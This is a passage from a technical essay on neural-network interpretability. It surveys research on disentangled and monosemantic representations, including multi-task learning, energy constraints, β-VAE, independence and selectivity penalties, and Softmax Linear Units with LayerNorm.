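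Their example has two possible features, φ₁ and φ₂. Positive examples lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and negative ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the two groups, so the best linear classifier gets three of the four points right and misclassifies the rarest. If the rarest is (−1, 0), the rule "positive when φ₁ is above ½" does as well as any other linear rule. It does not use φ₂, so a network biased towards using few features will drop φ₂.

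Suppose the narrower task contains only three of the points, with the negative point (0, 1) making up half of the examples and the two positive points a quarter each. A linear rule based on φ₂ classifies all of them correctly, but one based on φ₁ is right at most 75% of the time, because φ₁ places the negative point between the two positive ones. The pretrained network therefore fails at a task that was part of its training data.

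The example depends on the linear readout. The positive points all have |φ₁| = 1 and the negative ones φ₁ = 0, so a nonlinear readout could classify everything from φ₁ alone. Yang and colleagues exclude this case because they want to study networks that still make errors. They extend the argument to fine-tuning, in which all the weights can change, by treating small weight changes as only recombining a fixed set of functions. This approximation fails once the weights have moved far enough.

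Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images that paired a handwritten digit with a harder picture. The digit was a misleading feature that agreed with the label 99% of the time. They then fitted a new linear readout on balanced data, in which the digit did not help predict the label. Accuracy reached 94% when the harder picture showed clothing, compared with 97% for a network trained on balanced data from the start. It reached 81% when the harder picture was a photograph of a car or truck, compared with 90%.

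Zhang and Bottou (2023) trained four copies of ResNet-50 on the same photographs with different random seeds and joined their final features together. On the original task, the joined features scored 78.2%, barely better than the 77.6% of a single network with about as many parameters. But when the researchers fitted a linear readout to recognise plant and animal species, the joined features scored 46.6% and the single network's features 37.3%. The copies had apparently learned different features that were almost interchangeable for the original task.

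These results show that pretraining leaves out useful features, or at least leaves them in a form a linear readout cannot use. They do not show that the loss is permanent, as Yang and colleagues suggest, because a linear readout cannot create a new feature and full fine-tuning sometimes can. A structural constraint, such as a penalty that keeps features apart, does not help with features the network never learned.

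### Many tasks at once

A network trained on a single task can discard whatever that task does not need, so training it on many tasks should force it to keep more. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025) prove a version of this in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*. They also show that the network must store what it keeps in a convenient form.

In this setting, a point x consists of D hidden factors, such as the brightness and size of a disc. The network receives only a series of noisy measurements of x, all distorted by the same unknown nonlinear function. It must then answer N yes-or-no questions at once, each about which side of a boundary x lies on. Question i is whether cᵢ · x is greater than bᵢ, where cᵢ is a vector of length 1 and bᵢ is a threshold.

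Since the measurements are noisy, the best answer is a probability. After t measurements with noise of size σ, let μ be the best estimate of x. The probability of "yes" is then

Pᵢ = Φ(√t (cᵢ · μ − bᵢ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The quantity cᵢ · μ − bᵢ is the distance from μ to the boundary, so anyone who knows Pᵢ can work backwards to it:

cᵢ · μ − bᵢ = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(Pᵢ).

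Suppose there are two factors and σ/√t is 0.1. If a network gives a probability of 0.977 that x₁ is above zero, its estimate of x₁ must be about 0.2, because Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. If it also gives a probability of 0.5 that x₁ + x₂ is above zero, its two estimates must sum to zero, so its estimate of x₂ is about −0.2. The two probabilities determine both estimates, so any network that gives the correct probabilities must contain the information needed to recover x₁ and x₂.

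The theorem requires at least as many questions as factors, and the questions' directions must span the whole space. Ten questions about brightness, for example, would reveal nothing about size. The theorem also requires noise, because without it the correct probabilities are all 0 or 1, which show which side of each boundary a point is on but not how far away it is.

The last step of the network usually produces each probability by passing a weighted sum of activations through an S-shaped function. That function has nearly the same shape as Φ, so the weighted sum is roughly proportional to the distance, and a linear probe can recover each factor. If the boundaries are random and far more numerous than the factors, the theorem also guarantees that the directions for different factors are nearly perpendicular.

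Vafidis and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and on small transformers, the architecture behind language models. With two factors, they fitted a probe on three quarters of the space of possible points and tested it on the remaining quarter. In the recurrent networks, the probe explained 96% of the variance in that quarter, compared with 97% for a probe fitted on the whole space. With more factors, probes did badly when there were fewer questions than factors and much better when there were more. The transformers needed only about as many questions as factors to produce nearly perpendicular directions, while the recurrent networks needed many more. Extra noise during training also helped, and networks trained on three questions with more noise generalised as well as those trained on twelve with less.

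The individual neurons still responded to both factors. Perpendicular directions don't have to line up with the neuron axes, so this training can produce the mixed code for discs as easily as the unmixed one. It also doesn't single out brightness and size as the right factors, because their sum and difference are just as easy to read and just as perpendicular in an undistorted map of the two-dimensional space.

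The proof also assumes that the network answers every question optimally and that the boundaries between answers are straight in the space of factors. Vafidis and colleagues suggest their result could help explain why language models contain concepts that people recognise. Predicting the next word involves many kinds of question, but nobody knows how many factors are behind text or whether the questions span them.

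### Non-negative activity at a cost

In another theory, features line up with individual neurons because of limits on the neurons themselves. Biological neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that, in a simple linear model, these two constraints are enough to make each neuron represent at most one factor.

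Let the factors eₖ be independent, with mean 0 and variance s², and let each range from −a to a. Neuron j computes a weighted sum of them plus a bias,

zⱼ = Σₖ Mⱼₖeₖ + bⱼ,

and must never be negative. The total variance of the neurons is fixed, so that the network cannot save energy by switching everything off. The energy is the average of Σ zⱼ², which equals the total variance plus Σ bⱼ². Only the biases can therefore make one arrangement cheaper than another.

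Neuron j stays nonnegative only if its bias covers the worst case, in which every factor takes its least favourable extreme at once. The smallest bias that does this is aΣₖ|Mⱼₖ|. For a given variance Σₖ Mⱼₖ²s², this sum is smallest when only one weight is nonzero. A neuron that mixes factors therefore needs a larger bias and uses more energy.

Suppose the brightness u and the size v of a disc each vary uniformly and independently between −1 and 1. In the tidy code, both neurons need a bias of 1. In the mixed code, (u + v)/√2 can fall as low as −√2, so both need a bias of √2. Both codes have the same variance, but the total energy is 2.67 for the tidy code and 4.67 for the mixed one. An energy penalty can therefore distinguish two codes that a test for independence cannot.

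Whittington and colleagues trained networks with a ReLU or a penalty on negative activations, plus penalties on squared activations and squared weights. Without the weight penalty, a network could shrink its activations and compensate with larger weights in the next layer. Small linear networks with six factors learned separate neurons for each factor when all of these constraints were present, but learned neurons that mixed factors when any one was missing. A penalty that only encouraged sparse activity did not separate the factors. In deeper networks with nonlinear inputs, the early layers still mixed the factors and the later ones separated them. On Shapes3D, a dataset of simple scene images, a generative model with these constraints scored as well as or better than many methods designed for disentanglement.

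Ordinary training already includes part of this recipe, since ReLUs prevent negative activations and weight decay penalises large weights, but it does not usually penalise activity. The theory also requires enough neurons for every factor to have its own, and a network in superposition has too few.

### When entangled factors stay entangled

The proof assumes that the factors are independent. Whittington and colleagues simulated an animal navigating two worlds, one where objects moved between episodes and one where they stayed in place. When the objects moved, some neurons represented the animal's location and others its position relative to the objects. When the objects stayed in place, each of these could be predicted from the other, and the same neurons represented both. Similarly, in recordings from rats, the firing patterns of grid cells, which track location, sometimes shift towards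 rewarded places and sometimes do not.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) showed that factors don't have to be independent for a network to represent them in separate neurons. A neuron's bias has to cover the worst case that actually occurs, so separation depends on whether the factors take their extreme values together.

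Suppose the brightest and dimmest discs are always of average size, and the largest and smallest are always of average brightness. On a graph of brightness against size, the discs then fill a diamond instead of a square. Brightness and size are still uncorrelated, but their sum never falls below −1, so the mixed neurons need a bias of only about 0.71, and the mixed code now has a lower penalty than the separate one.

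| Combinations that occur | Energy of the tidy code | Energy of the mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| All of them (a square) | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| No two extremes together (a diamond) | 2.33 | 1.33 |

For two factors with mean 0, each oriented so that its minimum is no further from 0 than its maximum, the exact condition for separate neurons is

(min(w₁u + w₂v))² + 2w₁w₂Cov(u, v) > (w₁ min u)² + (w₂ min v)²

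for every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂. Each minimum is taken over the data. If the condition fails for even one pair, the cheapest code contains a mixed neuron. It holds whenever all four extreme combinations occur, even if the factors are correlated.

Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best code from separate to mixed. They also trained a nonlinear network on images with one lit pixel to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and its position within that region. Removing the extreme combinations of region and position from the data made the neurons mix the two features. Removing other combinations, or adding correlations while keeping the extremes, had a much smaller effect.

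Correlated features in natural data do not have to end up in the same neurons, but whether they do may depend on whether the dataset happens to include certain rare examples. If two features never reach their extremes together, a constraint on energy will make it harder to train a network with a separate neuron for each.

### The same picture from different internals

These theories describe the best solution under certain constraints. Gradient descent does not always find that solution, and it may not be possible to tell from the final loss which one it has found. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks that each draw a single picture.

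Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture. Each neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, so a person can see what it contributes. The comparison uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the chosen networks at random, sometimes adding neurons or connections. The visitors had no fixed target, and one line of descent happened to produce a picture of a skull.

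Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an ordinary layered one, gave a copy of it new random weights and trained the copy by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks produced pictures that looked identical. In the original, evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons showed irregular patches, and the left and right sides did not match until the output.

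The researchers changed one weight at a time in both networks. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the mouth or closed one eye and left a recognisable skull. In the trained network, these changes distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. The researchers chose which examples to show but also published the full set.

According to the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, ordinary training tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled. In an entangled representation, things that should be independent affect each other, much as in a polysemantic neuron. In a fractured one, the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, as when it draws the two halves of a symmetric face separately. A network could be fractured without being entangled. If one neuron responded only to sums about pencils and another only to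 sums about chickens, both might count as monosemantic, yet the network would have no single mechanism for addition.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network contained the same tidy features, merely rotated away from the neuron axes. They looked along the directions of greatest variance instead of at single neurons, and changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disordered, so a simple rotation is unlikely, though another way of reading the activations might reveal tidy features.

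They suspect that the order of learning matters most. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like faces, so later details could build on the symmetry. Gradient descent was trained on the finished picture from the start. An experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011) supports this explanation over one based on evolution itself. The same evolutionary algorithm produced much larger networks than the originals when it was used to reproduce a fixed target.

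### Whether gradient descent is to blame

Later work found that gradient descent can do better when the network has suitable wiring and depth. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, reset its weights and trained it again. Some of its neurons then showed symmetric patterns. Symmetric patterns also appeared in an initially dense network after repeated rounds of removing neurons that duplicated others and retraining the rest, which cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343. They did not appear when three standard pruning methods left the same number of weights, or when networks were too shallow or too deep for the picture.

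To score the networks, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass this check. A weight that barely affects the picture also passes, so a high score can reflect robustness as well as good organisation.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept the architecture and changed the loss. Two of them had also worked on the original comparison. They trained a small autoencoder to compress the pattern of each neuron's activations across the inputs, and added its reconstruction error to the task loss:

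L = L_task + λ L_compress

Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the main network is rewarded for producing them. Rescaling the activations first prevents the network from reducing the reconstruction error by shrinking them. The autoencoder learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best, so that it does not adapt to the irregular ones.

A network trained in this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more symmetric neurons. Sheppard and colleagues then trained transformers to divide numbers modulo 97, a task on which networks typically memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With ordinary weight decay, one typical run needed about 79,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. The best version of the added loss cut the number of steps by a factor of about 12. Each step also involves running and updating the autoencoder, so the reduction in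 computation is smaller. The loss rewards regular patterns, which don't necessarily give every feature its own neuron.

### From one skull to a language model

The skull example proves that two networks can behave identically on every possible input and still be organised very differently inside. This is true of networks of any size, so good performance alone is never evidence that a network is well organised inside. The example doesn't establish how often large models are fractured, which is hard to judge from pictures because the skull networks and large models are a poor match.

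A network that draws one picture is trained on every pixel and never has to handle a new input, so it gains nothing from learning one rule for both halves of the picture. A language model has to handle sentences that were not in its training data and fit an enormous range of text into a limited number of weights. Both requirements should favour reusable mechanisms. The comparison also favours the evolved networks, because people selected the pictures and a compact network originally drew each target.

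Kumar and colleagues look for direct evidence in the behaviour of language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, added pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. The researchers acknowledge that it might have acquired a single mechanism for addition or just covered more cases with separate ones. Correct answers cannot show which is true, and neither can a few wrong ones, which might only reflect how often certain words appear in the training data.

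Studies of models' internals are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite one in which a network trained on Othello moves tracked the board with a large collection of narrow rules, many of them specific to a few squares. They also cite research showing that language models do arithmetic partly with rules that work only in certain ranges. These findings fit the hypothesis, but they come from narrow tasks and don't show how common such sets of rules are elsewhere.

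More varied training might encourage reuse. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or trillions of them. When Do and colleagues trained one small network on three pictures, the orderly structure they had obtained with single pictures broke down. Three pictures may be enough to make a small network's features compete for neurons, but they are far too few to show whether a network would learn what skulls have in common.

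## Penalties that push features apart

The hard part of adding a structural penalty, λ L_structure, to the task loss is choosing what to penalise. A formula for "one feature per neuron" would require a list of the features, which designers don't have, so they penalise something they can measure, such as statistical dependence between neurons.

### The β-VAE

The best-known example comes from *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017). It modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network in two halves. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from that code. For each dimension i of the code, the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a noise level σᵢ. The decoder receives

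zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ,

where εᵢ is a fresh random draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Training minimises

L = reconstruction error + β Σ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²).

The sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the code for an image is from a set of independent standard normal variables. A dimension adds nothing to the sum if its mean is 0 and its noise level is 1 for every image, but then it carries no information about the image. To transmit information, the encoder has to spread the means apart or reduce the noise, and both increase the penalty. A larger β therefore penalizes information more heavily, and β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE.

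A higher β also favours independent dimensions. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) showed that the average KL penalty is the sum of three quantities: the information the code carries about the image, the statistical dependence between its dimensions (called total correlation), and the distance of each dimension's distribution from the standard normal. Raising β penalises all three more heavily. Penalising total correlation makes the dimensions more independent, while penalising information makes the reconstructions worse. When Chen and colleagues applied the higher weight to total correlation alone, they got better disentanglement at high β and a better model of the data.

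### Why the axes can line up with the factors

Independence alone cannot distinguish the tidy code for discs from the mixed one. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the β-VAE often finds the tidy code because some factors matter more than others for reconstruction, and each dimension has its own noise level.

A small calculation supports this. Suppose the brightness u and size v of a disc are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A squared error of D in brightness costs aD, and the same error in size costs bD. Transmitting a variable with a squared error of D requires a KL divergence of at least ½ ln(1/D). The tidy code therefore has a loss of

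aD_u + bD_v + (β/2)(ln(1/D_u) + ln(1/D_v)),

which is lowest at D_u = β/(2a) and D_v = β/(2b). It transmits the more important factor more precisely. In the mixed code, noise in either dimension affects brightness and size equally, so the best it can do is to transmit both with the same error, β/(a + b). Its loss is higher by

β ln((a + b)/(2√(ab))).

This is about 0.22β when a = 4 and b = 1. When a = b, it is zero, so nothing favours the tidy code.

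The same calculation shows that a high β can make the model discard information. The error in size, β/(2b), reaches 1 when β = 2b. This equals the variance of size, so from that point the code with the lowest loss leaves size out.

Burgess and colleagues trained a simplified model to draw white shapes on a black background and found that it learned to use the factors in order of importance. They gave it the true factors but limited how much information it could use, raising the limit during training from 0.5 to 25 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At first the model used only the shape's position, since a misplaced shape gets many pixels wrong. By 7.3 nats it also reproduced the size, by 15.4 the kind of shape and by 23.8 the rotation. They proposed raising the limit gradually in the β-VAE too, so that it could separate the important factors early and add finer detail later.

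On a similar dataset of shapes, Higgins and colleagues reported a disentanglement score of 99.23% with β = 4, compared with 61.58% for the ordinary VAE and 84.9% for principal component analysis, a simple linear method. To compute the score, they took pairs of images that shared the value of one factor and trained a linear classifier to identify that factor from the differences between the codes. This early classifier-based score can reach 100% with a factor still entangled, so 99% does not mean that each factor had its own dimension. Higher values of β also made reconstructions blurrier, and the code could lose factors that change only a few pixels.

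### Independent factors can be remixed

Suppose A and B are independent features with equal variance, and two neurons output A + B and A − B. The neurons are uncorrelated, so a penalty on correlation is already at its minimum even though each neuron mixes both features. If the features are normally distributed, the neurons are also independent, so no stricter test of independence can detect the mixing. For other distributions, a stricter test sometimes can. For example, if A and B each vary uniformly between −1 and 1, the neurons are dependent, because A + B can equal 2 only when both features are 1, which forces A − B to be 0.

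Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that even requiring features to be independent does not rule out mixtures of the underlying factors. For any two or more independent factors z that vary continuously, there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, so its dimensions are also independent, but each dimension of f(z) depends on every factor in z.

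For two factors that vary uniformly between 0 and 1, such a function can convert each to a normal variable, rotate the pair by 45 degrees and convert back. This turns the values (0.9, 0.5) into about (0.82, 0.18). Changing only the second factor, from 0.5 to 0.9, changes both outputs, giving about (0.97, 0.5). Over the whole dataset, however, the outputs are uniform and independent, like the original factors.

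If a process generates images from z, another process could generate exactly the same images from f(z). An algorithm trained only on the images cannot determine which process produced them, however many images it has. A code that separates the factors in z must mix those in f(z), and vice versa. The algorithm therefore needs labels or an assumption about the factors that suits the data.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that favours the right solution. The difference between a and b in the disc example is structure of this kind, but it favours whichever factors have the most unequal effects on the pixels, which may not be the factors a person would name.

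Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, so a model with bad settings could outscore one with good settings by chance. Classifiers trained on the representations of higher-scoring models also did not reliably need fewer examples.

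Most of the methods penalise dependence between the noisy values zᵢ, but researchers usually treat the means μᵢ as the representation. In the experiment, as the penalty grew stronger, the noisy values generally became less dependent while the means became more dependent. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises the covariance of the means. Noise can hide a correlation almost completely. If two means are identical and have a variance of 0.01, and each dimension adds independent noise with a variance of 0.99, the means have a correlation of 1 but the noisy values have a correlation of only 0.01.

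### Factors that occur together

These methods assume independent factors, but many real factors are correlated. People with long feet tend to be tall, for example, although one can imagine changing either without the other. Träuble, Creager and colleagues proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021) that when factors are correlated, a VAE-like model with independent code dimensions can match the data perfectly only if its code is entangled. A model with a separate dimension for each factor would generate too many short people with long feet, so the training objective favors an entangled code.

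They trained 4,260 models on images in which they had correlated a pair of factors. When the size of an object strongly predicted the viewing angle, one dimension of the code often followed the common trend and another followed deviations from it. This is close to the A + B and A − B of the earlier example. On a scale where higher means harder to separate, the pair scored 0.38, compared with 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. With a weak correlation, it scored 0.13. The effect was smaller on two other datasets, at 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, did not reveal the problem.

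A few labels were enough to remove much of the mixing. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicted the two factors from the two mixed dimensions, then replaced those dimensions with its predictions. The score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labelled images, and to 0.15 with 10,000. The linear version failed in some cases, such as when a factor had no natural order or when the mixing involved more than two dimensions.

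Weak supervision worked better, and nobody had to name a factor. The model trained on pairs of images that differed in one factor, without being told which. The method finds the code dimensions that differ most between the two images and makes the others equal by averaging them across the pair. If each dimension encodes one factor, this loses no information, because only one dimension has changed. If two dimensions instead encode A + B and A − B, changing A changes both, so averaging either one loses information and makes the reconstruction worse. Reconstruction error, which could not distinguish the two codes before, is now lower for the code with one factor per dimension.

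Although these pairs never broke the correlation, models trained on them often had perfect disentanglement scores, even when the correlation was strong. Neighbouring video frames might supply similar pairs, since little changes between them. For traits such as a person's sex or race, suitable pairs may be impossible to collect.

### When every factor has a label

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model can mix correlated factors even when all of them are labelled. In its simplest example, a model receives noisy measurements x₁ and x₂ of two factors, s₁ and s₂, whose correlation is 0.8. It learns to predict both factors from labelled examples. The best prediction of s₁ on the training data is 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂, which includes x₂ because the correlation helps to compensate for the noise in x₁. Extra labels from the same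 data would not change this. If the correlation later disappears, including x₂ makes the prediction less accurate.

Funke and colleagues compared this solution with two others. One requires the predictions to be independent of each other. The other requires only conditional independence, which means that the two predictions must be independent among examples with the same true value of s₁, and likewise for s₂.

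| Training requirement | Prediction of s₁ depends on | Variance explained at correlation 0.8 | Variance explained at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Labels and independence | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Labels and conditional independence | x₁ only | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Requiring independence made the model much worse even on the training distribution. The true factors are dependent, so two independent predictions cannot both be right, and the model has to subtract part of one measurement from the other to make them independent. Requiring conditional independence instead allows the predictions to reflect the correlation between the factors, but prevents the model from using one factor to predict the other. This reduced accuracy on the training distribution by one percentage point, and accuracy did not fall when the correlation disappeared.

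Funke and colleagues enforced conditional independence in networks by giving each labelled attribute its own part of the code. They took examples with the same label for one attribute and shuffled the other parts of the code among them. A second network tried to tell shuffled codes from real ones, and the encoder learned to make the two indistinguishable. They trained on photographs of faces in which most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. A classifier trained on labels alone misclassified 49% of the rare unsmiling men, and the conditional penalty reduced this to 25%. The method works only for attributes with distinct categories, and the designer has to know which correlations the network should ignore.

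Labels don't always fail in this way. In the main dataset that Träuble and colleagues repaired with 100 labels, the factors determine the image exactly, so the model doesn't need a correlation to compensate for noise.

### Rewarding and punishing selective neurons

Other penalties act on single neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, studied class selectivity, which is how strongly a neuron favours one of the classes that the network has to name. For each neuron they computed

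SI = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for one that responds to a single class. They trained image classifiers with the loss

L = L_task − α × (average SI),

so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α punishes it. They did not apply the term to the output layer, which has to be selective.

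Without the added term, the classifier ResNet18 had an average selectivity index of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57% on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. At α = −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. At α = −3, the index was 0.12 and accuracy returned to its original level. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy below that level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. On an easier dataset, another network kept its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5 and lost only about two points when selectivity fell nearly to zero.

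The penalty might only have moved selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sum of neurons with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last layers, so the penalty had removed selectivity rather than just moving it.

These results are a reason not to reward class selectivity, but they don't show that monosemantic neurons are harmful. A neuron that responds only to fur is monosemantic, yet it has a low class selectivity index because many classes of animal have fur. Pushing every neuron towards a single class discourages features that several classes could share, which may be why it damages accuracy so quickly.

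The timing of a penalty also matters. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found that selectivity in the early and middle layers of a larger classifier, ResNet-50, rises sharply in the first pass through the data and then recedes. A strong penalty on selectivity (α = −20) clearly reduced accuracy when it applied from the start, but had little effect when it began after the first pass or later. When the researchers removed the early penalty, the network took more than 20 further passes to recover. A mild penalty (α = −1) made little difference whenever it began, and rewarding selectivity early did not help. Ranadive and colleagues suspect that selective neurons provide crude shortcuts while the network is still nearly linear, but they have not explained why later training depends on them.

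### Uncorrelated neurons in a small language model

The essay *Training for Interpretability* (2026) reports preliminary results from a language model with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A penalty on correlation between neurons, which the author calls an orthogonality penalty, reduced that correlation by about 40%. But polysemanticity, measured by how evenly a neuron's activity spreads over categories of context, rose by about 15%. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was about 1.5 points higher than the baseline of 19.8.

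The A + B and A − B example shows why a fall in correlation need not reduce mixing. It does not explain the rise in polysemanticity, but the evidence for that rise is weak. In a manual inspection of 20 neurons from each model, five were monosemantic in the baseline and four under the penalty. Directly penalising the spread over categories reduced that spread by about 20% and raised perplexity by about half a point. A hard limit on the number of active neurons did better than any of the penalties.

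### Why λ has a narrow useful range

In the TinyStories experiment, the useful values of λ lay between about 0.001 and 0.01. At 0.1, the direct penalty on polysemanticity ruined the model's predictions and increased polysemanticity. Higgins and colleagues found a similar pattern in the β-VAE, where disentanglement rose with β and then fell. When β is too high, the code has fewer usable dimensions than there are factors, so it mixes the factors again.

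λ has a lower limit because each training step follows the gradient of L_task plus λ times the gradient of L_structure. If λ is very small, the task gradient and the random variation between batches outweigh the penalty's contribution. λ also has an upper limit because a network can reduce a penalty by discarding features.

In the toy model with two features and one dimension, when each feature is present 1% of the time, the loss is about 0.0033 higher if the network drops one feature than if both share the dimension. Suppose a penalty adds λ to the loss whenever two features share a dimension. Sharing still gives the lower loss until λ reaches about 0.0033, so the penalty changes nothing below that value, and above it the network drops a feature. No value of λ separates the two features, because the model has only one dimension.

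With a spare dimension, any positive λ favours separation in principle. A real network may have room to separate some features but not others, so λ has to be large enough to separate those that have room and small enough not to delete the rest. The λ at which a feature is deleted also depends on how often it occurs. For a pair that is present 10% of the time, the threshold for dropping one is about 0.028. A λ below that but above the threshold for a rarer pair would delete a rare feature and leave the common pair mixed. Rare features are deleted first, and losing them barely raises the average loss.

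A good value of λ for one network may not suit another. Higgins and colleagues found that codes with more dimensions needed a higher β, and they expected the best value to vary with the dataset and architecture. They suggested choosing β with a small set of labels or, without any, by changing each dimension and looking at the resulting images. Locatello and colleagues tested whether labels from one dataset could guide the choice of method and penalty strength for another. Even when they measured disentanglement the same way on both datasets, the best settings from one did at least as well as a random choice on the other in only 59.3% of trials.

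## Limiting how many neurons can fire

A limit on the number of active neurons is part of the layer and needs no λ. One such limit outperformed the penalties in the TinyStories experiment.

Suppose only the neuron with the largest activation in a layer can fire. The others output zero, so gradient descent adjusts only the neuron that fired. If firing lowered the loss, the adjustment makes that neuron respond more strongly to similar inputs, so it is more likely to fire on them again. Small differences at the start of training therefore grow, and different neurons come to respond to different inputs. The limit also prevents a feature from being spread over many neurons, because most of them would output zero. But a layer with few active neurons passes on less information about each input, so it usually needs more neurons to perform as well.

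### A softmax inside the layer

Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP layers, which process each token separately and contain the neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinear function in the MLP layers so that neurons compete. The usual function multiplies each neuron's input xᵢ by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on xᵢ alone. In their replacement, SoLU, that number depends on the whole layer:

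SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The fraction is called a softmax. Its values add up to 1 across the layer, so a large input to one neuron lowers the fractions for the others. For example, the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature concentrated in one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength.

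SoLU on its own seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding a LayerNorm (the rescaling step that distorted Drori's circuits) directly after SoLU closed this gap. Models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters then had the same loss as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

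To measure interpretability, three of the researchers looked at text on which a neuron fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had a minute or two to find one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons had such a rule without SoLU and about 60% had one with it. In the 64-layer model, the shares were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons from each model, that difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the SoLU model and the ordinary one, so the LayerNorm may account for some of the improvement.

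### How LayerNorm lets superposition back in

LayerNorm subtracts the layer's average activation from every neuron and divides the results by their standard deviation. If all the activations are a hundred times smaller, the standard deviation is too, so the output stays the same. This means that when SoLU shrinks all the activations in a layer, LayerNorm scales them back up.

In this example, a layer has eight neurons and two features. The aligned feature gives one neuron an input of 4, and the spread feature gives four other neurons an input of 1 each. The table leaves out LayerNorm's learned constants, and its last column shows how far a neuron's value is above the value of the neurons that received no input.

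| Features present | Neuron | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned only | Aligned | 4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Spread only | Each spread neuron | 1 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| Both | Aligned | 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Both | Each spread neuron | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

When the spread feature is alone, SoLU cuts it to 0.18. All the activations in the layer are then small, so LayerNorm divides by a small standard deviation and raises the feature to 2. When the aligned feature is also present, it largely determines the standard deviation, and the spread feature stays at 0.04. Features in superposition can therefore still affect the output if no strong aligned feature is active.

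Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models had one tier of features aligned with neurons and another hidden in small activations. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Far more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, and the person sorting knew which examples came from which side of the LayerNorm. Still, performance recovered once superposition was possible again, which suggests that the original models were using it.

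LayerNorm also cancels the denominator of the softmax, because dividing every activation by the same number makes no difference to its output:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

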